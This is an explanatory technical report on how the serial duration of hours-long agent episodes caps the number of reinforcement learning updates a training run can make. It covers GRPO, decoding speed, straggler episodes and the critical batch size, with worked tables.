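# Serial wall-clock time as a limit on reinforcement learning with hours-long episodes

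## The training loop and the number of updates a run can hold

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make better attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis of training systems by the research firm SemiAnalysis, credits reinforcement learning with much of the ability of current coding assistants.

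Most published work trains on tasks that a model finishes in seconds or minutes, such as competition mathematics, but building software or running an experiment can take a model hours. Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before. No round can be shorter than the attempts inside it, so a run of fixed length can fit only a limited number of rounds. More chips do not remove this limit, because it comes from serial time, the real time taken by steps that must run one after another.

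### How the loop works

An episode, which many papers call a "rollout", is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the scored result. The policy is the model being trained, with the weights it has at a given moment. Chen and colleagues divide a training system into three parts. The generator runs the policy on the prompts, the environment executes what the policy produces and returns a reward, and the trainer computes new weights and sends them to the generator. In a coding task, the environment might be an isolated virtual machine that runs the policy's program against tests, and the reward might be the share of tests passed.

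Agents are models that act through tools over many turns, and each of their episodes contains a smaller loop. *ROSE* (2026) explains that the policy observes the current state, chooses an action and waits for the environment to move to a new state, and repeats these steps until the episode ends. A reward worker then assigns a single number to the whole sequence.

The usual recipe for turning these numbers into weight changes is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first reasoning models, sets out the method. The policy attempts every prompt several times, sixteen in DeepSeek's case, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of its group:

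advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and four of the sixteen attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The optimizer then changes the weights to make the actions in successful episodes more probable and those in failed episodes less probable. GRPO multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio, which is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. To prevent abrupt changes in the policy, the formula gives no further benefit once this ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. DeepSeek's version also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which some later recipes drop.

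If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, each attempt's advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. This happens often. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the model solved 55% of the problems on all sixteen attempts.

The rounds have to run in sequence because the scores describe the policy that made the attempts. After an update, the policy makes different mistakes, and it takes new episodes to expose them. Some tasks also become teachable only after earlier rounds have raised the policy's success rate. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries, about 85% of groups of sixteen attempts contain no success and so provide no training signal. At a success rate of 20%, that share falls to about 3%. A very large first batch would catch more of the rare successes, but it would not show what the policy would do after learning from them.

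A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the policy and collect twice as many episodes in the same time. Each episode still takes as long as before, because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the ones before it, and an agent cannot choose its next command until it has the output of the previous one. Faster chips, or more chips per copy, can shorten an episode somewhat.

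### The synchronous ceiling

In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, each update waits until every episode in its batch has finished. *ARC* (2026), a paper on making this arrangement more efficient, describes the wait as a barrier between the generation and training phases. A GRPO group is usable only when all its attempts have finished and received their rewards, because GRPO computes advantages from the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and an incomplete group would generally give different advantages.

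The number of updates follows directly. Let T be the duration of the run and t the duration of an episode. Strictly, t is the duration of the slowest episode in the batch, since one straggler holds up all the others. A round then takes t plus the time needed to compute the update and distribute the new weights. Rounds cannot overlap, so K rounds take K times as long as one, and

K = T / (t + training time)

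The number of chips does not appear in the expression for K, the number of updates. It affects B, the number of episodes per update, and the run collects K × B episodes in total. With eight-hour episodes and negligible training time, a 90-day run makes 270 updates whether it runs 1,000 episodes at once or 100,000. It finishes 270,000 episodes in the first case and 27 million in the second.

For a run of 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the ceiling looks like this:

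| Episode duration | Updates, with negligible training time | Updates, with 125 seconds of training each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 129,600 | 42,032 |
| 15 minutes | 8,640 | 7,586 |
| 1 hour | 2,160 | 2,087 |
| 8 hours | 270 | 268 |
| 24 hours | 90 | 89 |
| 1 week | 12 | 12 |

The 125 seconds come from *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In one of its main runs, a training step averaged 1,000 seconds. Generating the episodes took the full 1,000 seconds, and the trainer ran in parallel for 125 of them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build the same models, also found that generation took up most of the wall-clock time of reinforcement learning.

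Generating episodes does not always take up so much of the cycle. In one coding run by Chen and colleagues, the trainer waited for data only 30% of the time, so training itself was a substantial part of the cycle. The update counts in the left-hand column are therefore far too high for one-minute episodes.

In both columns, the figures from the one-hour row down are extrapolations. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote responses averaging more than 10,000 tokens, and an eight-hour episode could leave a much longer record to learn from, which would lengthen each update. Even if an update took a full hour, though, the ceiling in the eight-hour row would only fall from 270 to 240. A developer can also shorten an update, up to a point, by spreading the work over more chips, which can't be done with an episode.

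### Feedback rounds and optimizer steps

Published step counts can be ambiguous because "step" has two meanings. It can mean a feedback round, which is one full pass from acting with a policy to learning from the scored result, or an optimizer step, which is a single update to the weights. The two counts agree if the trainer makes one update per batch, but if it splits a large batch into pieces and updates after each one, there are more optimizer steps than feedback rounds.

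DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. In each round, it generated 8,192 outputs and split them at random into sixteen mini-batches of 512. Each training step, which DeepSeek defines as "a single policy update operation", used one mini-batch. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 650 rounds. It took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, which is roughly 18 minutes a round.

The gap can be wider. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a model that plans a robot's actions, holding the weights fixed while it collected 384 episodes per round. The version it reports comes from round six, after 206 optimizer steps, or about 34 per round. *QUEST* (2026), on agents that research questions on the web, counts 80 training steps and 320 optimizer steps for the same run because its trainer updated the weights four times before each transfer to the generator.

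In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) write the relation as k = B / B̂, where B is the number of prompts in the generated batch and B̂ is the number in each mini-batch.

The ceiling in the table applies to rounds. A run of 270 rounds with sixteen optimizer steps each makes 4,320 steps, but it collects new episodes, which show the effects of those steps on the policy's behaviour, only 270 times. Later steps in each round also use staler data. By the sixteenth mini-batch, the weights have changed fifteen times since the policy produced the episodes, and the importance ratio has to correct for the difference.

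### How long a run can last

The other quantity in the formula, T, need not be 90 days. A run three times as long would hold three times as many rounds. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, examined 38 frontier language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by computing power when it appeared. Their training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch expects this growth to end, because a run that starts later with better chips and methods would outperform a very long one.

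The argument comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. A developer with a fixed budget wants as much computation as possible by a deadline D and must choose a start date S. The computation that a dollar buys per unit of time grows exponentially at a rate g, so the total by the deadline is

F(S) = H₀ · e^(gS) · (D − S)

Waiting raises the exponential term and shrinks the time left. Setting the derivative to zero gives D − S = 1/g, so the best length for a run is one divided by the rate of progress. With hardware improvement alone, at 0.281 a year, this comes to about 3.6 years. Counting better algorithms as well brings it down to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets to 6.5 months. (If the developer can add newly bought chips during the run, the last figure rises to 10.2 months.)

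Epoch's later estimate uses faster algorithmic progress (a factor of 3 a year) and hardware progress of 1.35 times a year. As continuous annual rates, these are 1.10 and 0.30, and one divided by their sum is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If actual training times stay on trend, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

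The LessWrong post *empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which grew out of a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch and Harvard students, raises a serious objection to this account of how developers behave. It tested the model against 95 past runs, which used types of GPU that were 2.54 years old on average. Developers who trained for longer did not generally have worse hardware, so the trade-off at the centre of the model was hardly visible in the data. Researchers associated with the open-source group EleutherAI also said that they did not plan their runs this way. The post reports more than 95% confidence that the model misdescribes past decisions.

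It criticizes the explanation more than the number. The longest run in the data lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which contradicts only the tightest of the model's bounds. In a reply at the top of the post, Epoch concedes that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of releasing late, but still expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly. Epoch also notes that recent large runs often take up to 90 days, citing Meta's Llama 3.

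The model also leaves out the number of rounds a run can hold, which matters when episodes are long. In the model, a month of running time matters only for the computation that fits into it, so a later start on better chips can make up for a lost month, but it cannot make up for the rounds lost in that month. A developer short of rounds would therefore have some reason to train for longer than 1/g, despite the commercial pressure to release. The gain would be modest, since nine months hold about 810 rounds of eight-hour episodes and a full year holds 1,095.

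Ninety days is already a generous allowance for a reinforcement learning run, since published runs have been much shorter. R1-Zero took 198 hours, or a little over eight days. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 15 days, and its developers later repeated the run in six days with better infrastructure. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), about an open model of more than 100 billion parameters, mentions multi-week runs on 512 GPUs.

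### How many updates published runs used

Whether 270 updates are few depends on what they have to accomplish. Runs that trained agents have mostly used hundreds. *Tmax* (2026) trained agents that work at a computer's command line for 500 steps, with 256 episodes per batch and up to 64 tool calls per episode. *State2State* (2026) used 300 steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and 400 in ScienceWorld, a similar one of school science, after an optional preparatory phase of up to 80 steps. The 300 and 400 figures are more informative than most because the researchers chose them based on when ordinary training had converged.

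Runs on reasoning problems vary far more. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives one of the smallest counts for a large model, at 170 training steps. Those steps raised the 235-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1. *ThinkTwice* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 300 steps in about nine hours, and plain GRPO produced its best version of the model after 280 steps.

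At the high end, Khatri and colleagues trained one model for 7,400 steps and a larger one for 7,100 to test whether early progress predicts later progress. The 7,400-step run used 100,000 GPU-hours. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports training a model for science and mathematics problems in three phases of 300, 5,000 and about 700 steps, all on two GPUs and with responses of at most about 4,000 tokens. *BroRL* (2025) started from a model that had already been trained for 3,000 steps.

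The last column below shows how long each run would take if every round lasted eight hours and training were synchronous. None of these runs had rounds that long, so the times are extrapolations. Where a source gives only steps, the column counts each step as a round, which overstates the time if several steps shared a batch.

| Source | Tasks | Reported count | Time at eight hours a round |
|---|---|---|---|
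| *AgenticRoboRL* | Robot planning | 6 rounds (206 optimizer steps) | 2 days |
| *QUEST* | Web research | 80 steps (320 optimizer steps) | 27 days |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Reasoning | 170 steps | 57 days |
| *ThinkTwice* | Reasoning | 300 steps | 100 days |
| *State2State* | Text simulations | 300 and 400 steps | 100 and 133 days |
| *Tmax* | Command line | 500 steps | 167 days |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | Mathematics, code, logic | 650 rounds (10,400 optimizer steps) | 217 days |
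| *BroRL* (starting model) | Reasoning | 3,000 steps | 2.7 years |
| *Aryabhata 2* | Science and mathematics | about 6,000 steps | 5.5 years |
| Khatri and colleagues | Mathematics | 7,100 and 7,400 steps | 6.5 and 6.8 years |

A run of 270 rounds would be normal in current agent research but short compared with the largest reasoning experiments. Several of the runs, including those of Khatri and colleagues, used asynchronous training, in which updates continue while episodes are still running. With eight-hour episodes, that method would fit more updates into the same time than the column shows.

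The counts are also not the minimum needed. Researchers stop when the budget runs out or performance levels off, and larger batches can replace some updates until the batch reaches a critical size. More steps don't always help, either. BroRL continued training its 3,000-step model with the original method, and the mathematics score was still about 62 after 535 more steps. Those steps took 134 hours, or about 15 minutes each. At that pace, a 90-day run would fit more than 8,000 steps.

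Much of the spread comes from the starting point. The Qwen3 model had already learned from worked examples of reasoning and scored 70.1 before its 170 steps began. R1-Zero started from a model that had only been pre-trained and rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same competition. A developer who already has a capable agent and wants to improve it on longer tasks is closer to Qwen3's position, so 270 rounds look workable. However, that inference applies evidence from short episodes to long ones, and a single reward at the end of eight hours gives less information about which of many actions deserved it.

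A run that stops early may miss behavior that develops late in training. DeepSeek tracked how often R1-Zero wrote "wait" while checking its own reasoning. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent only after step 8,000. At R1-Zero's sixteen steps per round, a 90-day run with eight-hour rounds would complete 270 rounds and end at step 4,320. Reaching step 8,000 would take 500 rounds, or 167 days. With week-long episodes, a 90-day run would complete twelve rounds and end at step 192.

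## What sets the real duration of an episode

During an episode the policy alternates between writing and waiting for its tools. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HEDDLE*, split the duration of an episode into queueing, token generation and tools. With grading added, the sum is

t = queueing + (tokens × time per token × interference) + tools + grading

Queueing is the time the policy's requests spend waiting for a free place on a chip. Interference is the factor, at least 1, by which other episodes on the same chip slow an episode down.

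Generating tokens alone can take hours. At 50 tokens a second, a realistic speed for a large model, one million tokens take 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours, not counting the time spent running tools. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times the standard rate, which implies a standard rate of around 54 tokens a second.

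Only the tokens that the policy writes count towards this figure. Reading is much faster, because a chip can process all the tokens of a prompt or a tool's output in parallel. But an agent's whole history goes back into the model at every turn, so the total amount of reading grows with the square of the number of turns. Servers avoid most of this repetition by caching intermediate results for text the model has already read. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications and found cache hit rates of up to 99% for assistants such as Claude Code, which only add to the end of their history. The rate was 1% or lower for a research agent that rearranged its context at every turn.

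### Tools, environments and grading

The applications that Chang and colleagues measured took from seconds to several hours to run. Coding tasks often took more than ten minutes, and machine-learning research could take hours. In five of the ten applications, tools and environments took about as much time as the model, or more. The simulated desktop took over 70% of the time for an agent that operates a desktop computer, and running experiments took 90% for the machine-learning research agent. These agents handled one request at a time. On training hardware that handles many requests at once, token generation would probably take a larger share of the time.

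When Zhang and colleagues generated training episodes on short tasks, the model took much longer than its tools. The model needed tens of seconds for each step, while a tool call averaged less than half a second for programming-contest problems, about 1.4 seconds for web searches and about 0.05 seconds for mathematics.

Creating and running the isolated environments adds less time. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) ran fixed scripts of 150 actions on four kinds of infrastructure. The scripts took between 23.4 and 42.5 seconds, excluding the model's time. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells such environments. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110, but that matters mainly for short episodes. At the same speed, the actions in a 5,000-action episode would take 13 to 24 minutes. This estimate is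 extrapolated from a small code repository, and a large one would take longer to build and test.

Grading can take longer than the attempt when the task is easy. *Taming Scylla* (2026) timed a coding agent on a trivial task that three language models then judged. The agent worked for 25 to 41 seconds, and judging took 128 to 178 seconds, or 77–86% of the total. On harder tasks, the agent should account for more of the time. But some long tasks also have slow graders. If the task is to make a program faster, for instance, the grader may have to run the whole program several times.

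All of these terms change during a run. *Libra* (2026), a paper on managing the hardware for agent training, reports a run in which the average episode grew from about 2,500 to about 11,500 tokens. It also traces some of the differences between episodes to tool failures, which lead the model to diagnose the problem and retry, sometimes repeatedly. The maximum number of updates, T / t, can therefore fall during a run, and a planner who measures t in the first week may overestimate how many updates will fit.

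### Why decoding is slow

Because the model writes its tokens one at a time, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a single chip and short texts:

time per token = max( pN / W, 2Nb / C )

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, W the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of sequences the chip extends at once, and C its arithmetic operations per second. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

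A model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which is more than one NVIDIA H100 can hold. If it did fit, the chip, which reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, would take 42 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token and about 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one sequence. It would produce 24 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

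Spreading the weights over several chips speeds up generation because each chip reads a smaller part. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and Erdil estimates that the resulting delay grows with the square root of the number of chips. Past a certain point, another chip adds more time than it saves. For the 70-billion-parameter model, assuming 80 layers and Erdil's figure of one microsecond per exchange between neighbouring chips, speed peaks at about 236 tokens a second with about 26 chips. With 52 chips it falls to about 209. In 2024 the fastest GPU provider ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second, within a factor of two of the calculated peak.

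Newer models activate only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the data that must be read from memory. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) gives the example of GLM-5, which has to read about 21 gigabytes per token at low precision. A server with eight B200 chips can read 64 terabytes a second, enough for 3,047 tokens a second. The fastest result with conventional software was about 256 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to delays between the many small programs that a GPU launches and synchronises for each token.

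### Speed against total output

Once the chip has fetched the weights, it can use them for many sequences, so operators run episodes in batches. In Erdil's formula, batching doesn't slow the episodes until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, which happens at roughly 300 sequences in the H100 example. In practice the slowdown starts earlier, because the chip must also store and read a separate cache for each episode, and this cache grows with the episode's length. Chang and colleagues found that a single long coding session could fill up to 11 gigabytes of GPU memory.

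On a benchmark of short exchanges, SemiAnalysis found that raising the speed of each sequence from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the total output per GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second, a thirtyfold loss for a tenfold gain in speed. The simplified version of Erdil's model, which leaves out the caches and the limits on network bandwidth, predicts a much smaller tradeoff, with the fastest setting costing only about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

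A developer with a fixed number of chips must choose between more rounds and larger batches. Suppose each episode takes a million tokens and no tool time. At 25 tokens a second, an episode lasts 11.1 hours, and a 90-day synchronous run has time for 194 rounds. At 260 tokens a second, an episode lasts 64 minutes and the run has time for about 2,020 rounds, but each round has about 1/300 as many episodes. Keeping the batch the same size would take about 300 times as many chips. These figures extrapolate from the benchmark to much longer episodes, whose large caches would lower both speeds.

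The tradeoff between speed and cost depends on the system. For the model DeepSeek-R1, *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the cost on one eight-GPU machine at $9.41 per million tokens, and the machine reaches that cost only when a hundred users share it and each get 6 tokens a second. At that speed, a million-token episode lasts 46 hours. On a cluster of 96 GPUs, the cost drops to $0.26 per million tokens. New chips also change the tradeoff. NVIDIA reports that its Vera Rubin system produces up to 30 times more output per megawatt than the previous generation when both run at 160 tokens a second per user on an agent workload. SemiAnalysis, which designed the workload, has not yet reviewed that result.

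### Stragglers

A larger synchronous batch is more likely to contain a very slow episode that holds up the round. If one episode in a hundred runs past ten hours, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one, and a batch of 256 has a 92% chance. The average wait also grows with batch size. If durations followed an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the slowest episode would take 3.4 hours on average in a batch of 16, 6.1 hours in a batch of 256 and 8.9 hours in a batch of 4,096.

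Measured distributions have long tails too. In *APRIL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled answers of up to 32,768 tokens to mathematics problems. More than half ended within a few thousand tokens, but some ran almost to the limit. In the agent episodes that Zhang and colleagues timed, the slowest took over four times as long as the median. *Libra* reports that in a set of software-engineering tasks, the longest 10% of episodes accounted for more than half of total generation time.

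If the factor of four held for long tasks, a batch with a median of two hours would take eight hours to finish. It may well take longer, because these experiments capped episode length, which cut the longest episodes short (Zhang and colleagues stopped episodes at 40,000 tokens), and because long episodes have more time to fail. Chang and colleagues warn that a hardware or network failure is much more likely during a task that runs for hours. If an eight-hour episode crashed after seven hours and the system hadn't saved its state, the episode would have to restart from the beginning and would hold up its batch for fifteen hours.

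A strict time limit is the simplest remedy, but it cuts off attempts that might have succeeded, and hard problems often need the longest attempts. A scheduler also cannot rely on sorting the prompts by difficulty beforehand. Zhang and colleagues found that attempts at the same prompt differed widely in length. One attempt at a coding problem might pass its tests at once while another needs several rounds of repair.

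The Heddle system revises its forecast of each episode's length as the episode runs, using a small model to predict after every step how much is left. Episodes with a long way to go get priority in the queue instead of rejoining at the back after every tool call. They also run in smaller batches, with more GPUs per copy of the policy, while short episodes share GPUs in large batches. This speeds up the long episodes, which determine when the round ends. On 64 GPUs, with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, Heddle produced 1.1 to 2.5 times as many tokens per second as existing systems. At 2.5 times the throughput, generating a fixed batch of episodes takes 60% less time.

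The generation phases in those tests lasted hundreds of seconds. Heddle should also help with longer episodes if token generation takes up most of their time. It doesn't reduce the number of tokens or the time tools take, so it would do little to speed up an agent that spends 90% of its time on experiments.

APRIL starts training without waiting for the slow episodes, which run no faster than before. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the system requested 512 responses, stopped generating once 256 were complete and trained on those. It saved the unfinished responses and resumed them first in the next round. This raised throughput by 24–44% with GRPO, depending on the model and the data, and by 8–11% with DAPO, a related algorithm. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

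A resumed response continues under newer weights than it started with, and about 40% of the tokens in a typical round came from resumed responses. No response spanned more than five versions of the policy. An episode many times longer than a round would span more, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether that would do harm. They tested only mathematics problems without tools. To pause an agent in the middle of a task, a system must save the state of its environment as well as its text, which may not be possible with a running compiler or an external service.

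### Generating tokens faster

Speculative decoding can produce several tokens for each read of the weights. A drafting method that takes little compute, often a small model, predicts the next several tokens, and the policy checks them all in one pass. A rejection rule ensures that the accepted tokens follow the policy's probabilities. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) stresses this property because it makes the faster episodes as useful for learning as the slow ones.

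In the large training runs of *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, speculative decoding roughly doubled generation speed and made overall training 1.7 times faster. This would be consistent with generation taking about 82% of each cycle before the change. *PEARL* (2026) measured a similar share, 81.8%, in a run on software-engineering tasks, even though generation had four times as many GPUs as training. *Intern-S2-Preview* kept training the drafting model throughout the run because the policy it has to match changes at every update.

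How much speculative decoding helps depends on the workload. *BubbleSpec* (2026) explains that drafting and checking take extra time, which reduces the gain when batches are large. The technique is better suited to stragglers, because *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes how the batch shrinks as short responses finish, until a few long ones remain and most of the arithmetic capacity is idle. In a code-generation workflow, *AgentSpec* (2026) cut the 90th-percentile duration by a factor of up to 1.47 and the 99th-percentile duration by up to 1.39. Agents that write little and read long tool outputs gain less, because it speeds up only the writing.

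Faster hardware and software now offer larger gains, at least to paying customers. OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, which keep data in memory on the processor. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that the newer GPT-6 Astra runs at up to eight times the standard speed on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, software that merges the GPU's many small programs into one, and measured 494 tokens a second for a model of 744 billion parameters, though each server could handle only one request at a time. The much smaller Gemma 4 31B reached a median of 3,431 tokens a second on NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX with 100,000 tokens of context.

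| Tokens per second | Where the speed comes from | Time for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek-R1, a hundred users on eight GPUs | 46 hours |
| 25 | SemiAnalysis benchmark, high total output | 11.1 hours |
| 50 | Worked example | 5.6 hours |
| 260 | SemiAnalysis benchmark, low total output | 64 minutes |
| 494 | TileRT, one request per server | 34 minutes |
| 750 | GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | 22 minutes |
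| 3,431 | Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 5 minutes |

The rows cover different models and text lengths, and the times in the right-hand column are calculated as if the speed held for the whole million tokens. The fast services are also for customers who pay extra for speed. A training run would need that speed for thousands of episodes at once, with new weights after every update.

These speeds could probably increase somewhat. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Kozyrakis, 2025), a study of physical limits from NVIDIA's research group, concluded that hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens a second per user. Going beyond 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms.

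### Doing several things at once

An agent can also save time by making tool calls in parallel. If it needs three web searches of 1.4 seconds each and requests them together, it waits 1.4 seconds instead of 4.2. That saving is small compared with the tens of seconds the agent spends writing at each step, but running two forty-minute test suites in parallel saves forty minutes. Caching can remove some calls entirely. Chang and colleagues found that many searches in a commercial service repeated earlier ones, and that storing the results cut total search time by 19.3%.

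Sub-agents can shorten an episode by generating text in parallel. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, notes in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* that a chain of thought is inherently serial, so waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck. Parallel methods reduce the wait but use computing power less efficiently. If a million-token task needs 400,000 tokens of planning and assembly, and six sub-agents can share the other 600,000 equally, the longest path is 500,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the episode shrinks from 5.6 to 2.8 hours. Adding more sub-agents could not bring it below the 2.2 hours that the serial part takes, and each one has to read the background to its part of the task. Debugging is harder to divide because each attempted fix depends on how the last one failed.

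### Waiting that faster models do not shorten

As token generation gets faster, the rest of the episode takes a larger share of the time. The table below shows the effect of making only the model ten times faster, starting from an eight-hour episode. A 90-day synchronous run fits 270 episodes of that length. The 70% and 90% rows use the shares that Chang and colleagues measured for the desktop agent and the machine-learning research agent. Applying them to an eight-hour training episode is an extrapolation.

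| Share of time outside the model | New duration | Rounds in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 hours | 1,421 |
| 50% | 4.4 hours | 491 |
| 70% | 5.8 hours | 370 |
| 90% | 7.3 hours | 297 |

For the research agent, even an infinitely fast model would only raise the number of rounds from 270 to 300.

The remaining time depends on the task. Compiling a large program takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, though faster processors and saved results from earlier builds can reduce that time. Training a model inside the task requires updates that must run one after another, and extra chips speed up each update only to a point. A laboratory experiment may require waiting for cells to grow or a reaction to finish, which computer hardware can't speed up.

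A developer can replace slow steps in an episode with smaller training runs or simulations. The policy then gets results sooner, but some of what it learns from these substitutes may not carry over to the full-length task.

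## How larger batches reduce the number of updates needed

A 90-day synchronous run with eight-hour episodes allows only 270 rounds, but a developer with more chips can run more episodes in each round. Larger batches make each update more accurate, so the policy needs fewer updates to reach a given level of performance. Increasing the batch size saves many updates at first, but almost none once the batch is large enough.

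### Why averaging more episodes helps

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the average score fastest. Calculating it exactly would require every episode the policy could produce, so the trainer estimates it from a batch. A single episode gives a poor estimate because an agent can follow a good plan for hours and then fail because of one wrong command near the end. GRPO then makes all the actions in that episode less probable, including the good ones. The same plan succeeds in other episodes, so averaging over enough of them largely cancels out these accidents and leaves the effect of the plan.

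If the episodes are independent, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/B, so four times as many episodes halve the typical error. A more accurate estimate allows a larger step. When the estimate is mostly noise, a large step moves the weights mostly in random directions and can make the policy worse. The developer then has to take small steps, by setting a low learning rate, and average out the noise over many updates. A large batch does the same averaging in parallel, within one update.

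Even with a perfect gradient, each update can take only a limited step, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes to the current weights, and the best direction shifts as the weights move.

### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much each update gains from a larger batch. They treat training as the reduction of a loss, which in reinforcement learning is roughly the negative of the average score. G is the true gradient of the loss, H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single episodes. If the optimizer takes a step of size ε using a gradient estimated from B episodes, the loss changes on average by about

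−ε |G|² + ½ ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) / B)

The first term is the benefit of moving in the right direction, and it grows in proportion to the step. The rest is the harm from overshooting, which grows with the square of the step. Noise adds to the harm through tr(HΣ), the sum of the diagonal entries of HΣ, and a larger batch reduces that part. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best step size, and putting this back into the expression gives the best improvement to expect from one update:

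best step = ε_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

best improvement = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

Here ε_max and ΔL_max are the best step and the best improvement with a noise-free gradient, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. H is expensive to compute for a large model, so researchers usually measure a simpler version, which assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction:

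B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The gradient noise scale is the variance of the gradient from one episode, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Suppose it equals 2,000. The noise in one episode's gradient is then about 45 times as long as the true gradient. In a batch of 500 episodes, the noise is twice as long as the true gradient, and an update with the best step size achieves 20% of the improvement that a noise-free update would. With 2,000 episodes, the two are equally long, and the update achieves 50%. With 8,000, the noise is half as long as the true gradient, and the update achieves 80%.

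Measuring B_simple during training adds almost no computation. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the gradients that each GPU already computes from its own share of the batch before the system averages them. Noise makes a gradient longer, so the separate gradients are longer than their average, and comparing the lengths gives both tr(Σ) and |G|².

### Updates and episodes at each batch size

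If every update achieves only a fraction of the possible improvement, the run needs proportionally more updates:

K(B) = K_min (1 + B_crit / B)

K_min is the number of updates the run would need with an unlimited batch. B_crit, the critical batch size, takes the place of the noise scale, which varies during a run. McCandlish and colleagues find it by training at many batch sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Multiplying by B gives the number of episodes:

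B × K(B) = K_min (B + B_crit)

With very small batches, a run uses close to the minimum number of episodes, K_min × B_crit, but needs very many updates. At the critical batch size, it needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of episodes.

The table uses invented values, K_min = 200 and B_crit = 2,000. The times assume synchronous training with one update per round, negligible training time, and episodes that all last eight hours.

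| Episodes per update | Updates | Total episodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 million | 333 days |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.8 million | 133 days |
| 8,000 | 250 | 2 million | 83 days |
| 32,000 | 213 | 6.8 million | 71 days |
| Unlimited | 200 | Unlimited | 67 days |

Increasing the batch from 500 to 2,000 episodes per update saves 200 days and requires 300,000 more episodes, while increasing it from 8,000 to 32,000 saves 12 days and requires 4.8 million more.

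The last row is K_min × t, the minimum wall-clock time at any batch size. With day-long episodes, it would be 200 days. Only shorter episodes or a learning method that needs fewer updates can lower it.

To finish within K updates, a run needs a batch of B_crit / (K / K_min − 1) episodes. A 90-day run with eight-hour episodes has time for 270 updates, so it needs about 5,700 episodes per update. With ten-hour episodes, it would have time for only 216 updates and would need 25,000 episodes per update, all running at once. At 10.8 hours, it would have time for exactly 200 updates, which is K_min, so no finite batch would be large enough. Modestly underestimating episode length can therefore make a plan look feasible when it is impossible.

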